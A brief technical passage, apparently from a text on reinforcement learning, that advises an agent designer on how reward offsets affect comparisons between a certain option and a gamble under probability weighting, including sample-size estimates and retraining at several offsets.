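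The designer should also report how far apart the scores are outside the range. At an offset of 2, the agent would need about 32,000 sampled gambles before the gap of 0.01 was twice the standard error of the estimate. At an offset of −5, about a dozen would be enough. A sweep with a few hundred episodes per option would find the lower limit fairly accurately but could easily miss the upper one. Missing the upper limit matters less because the two options have almost the same score there.

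Comparing a fixed list of policies can miss the best one. At an offset of −2, the certain option scores 0, but an agent that gambles in one episode out of 1,000 scores about 0.003, because the weighting functions inflate tiny chances of a gain more than tiny chances of a loss. The designer should retrain the agent at a few of the offsets as well as rescoring old returns. If episodes begin in different states, the designer should also vary the offset separately for each start state, since shaping can produce a different offset for each one.
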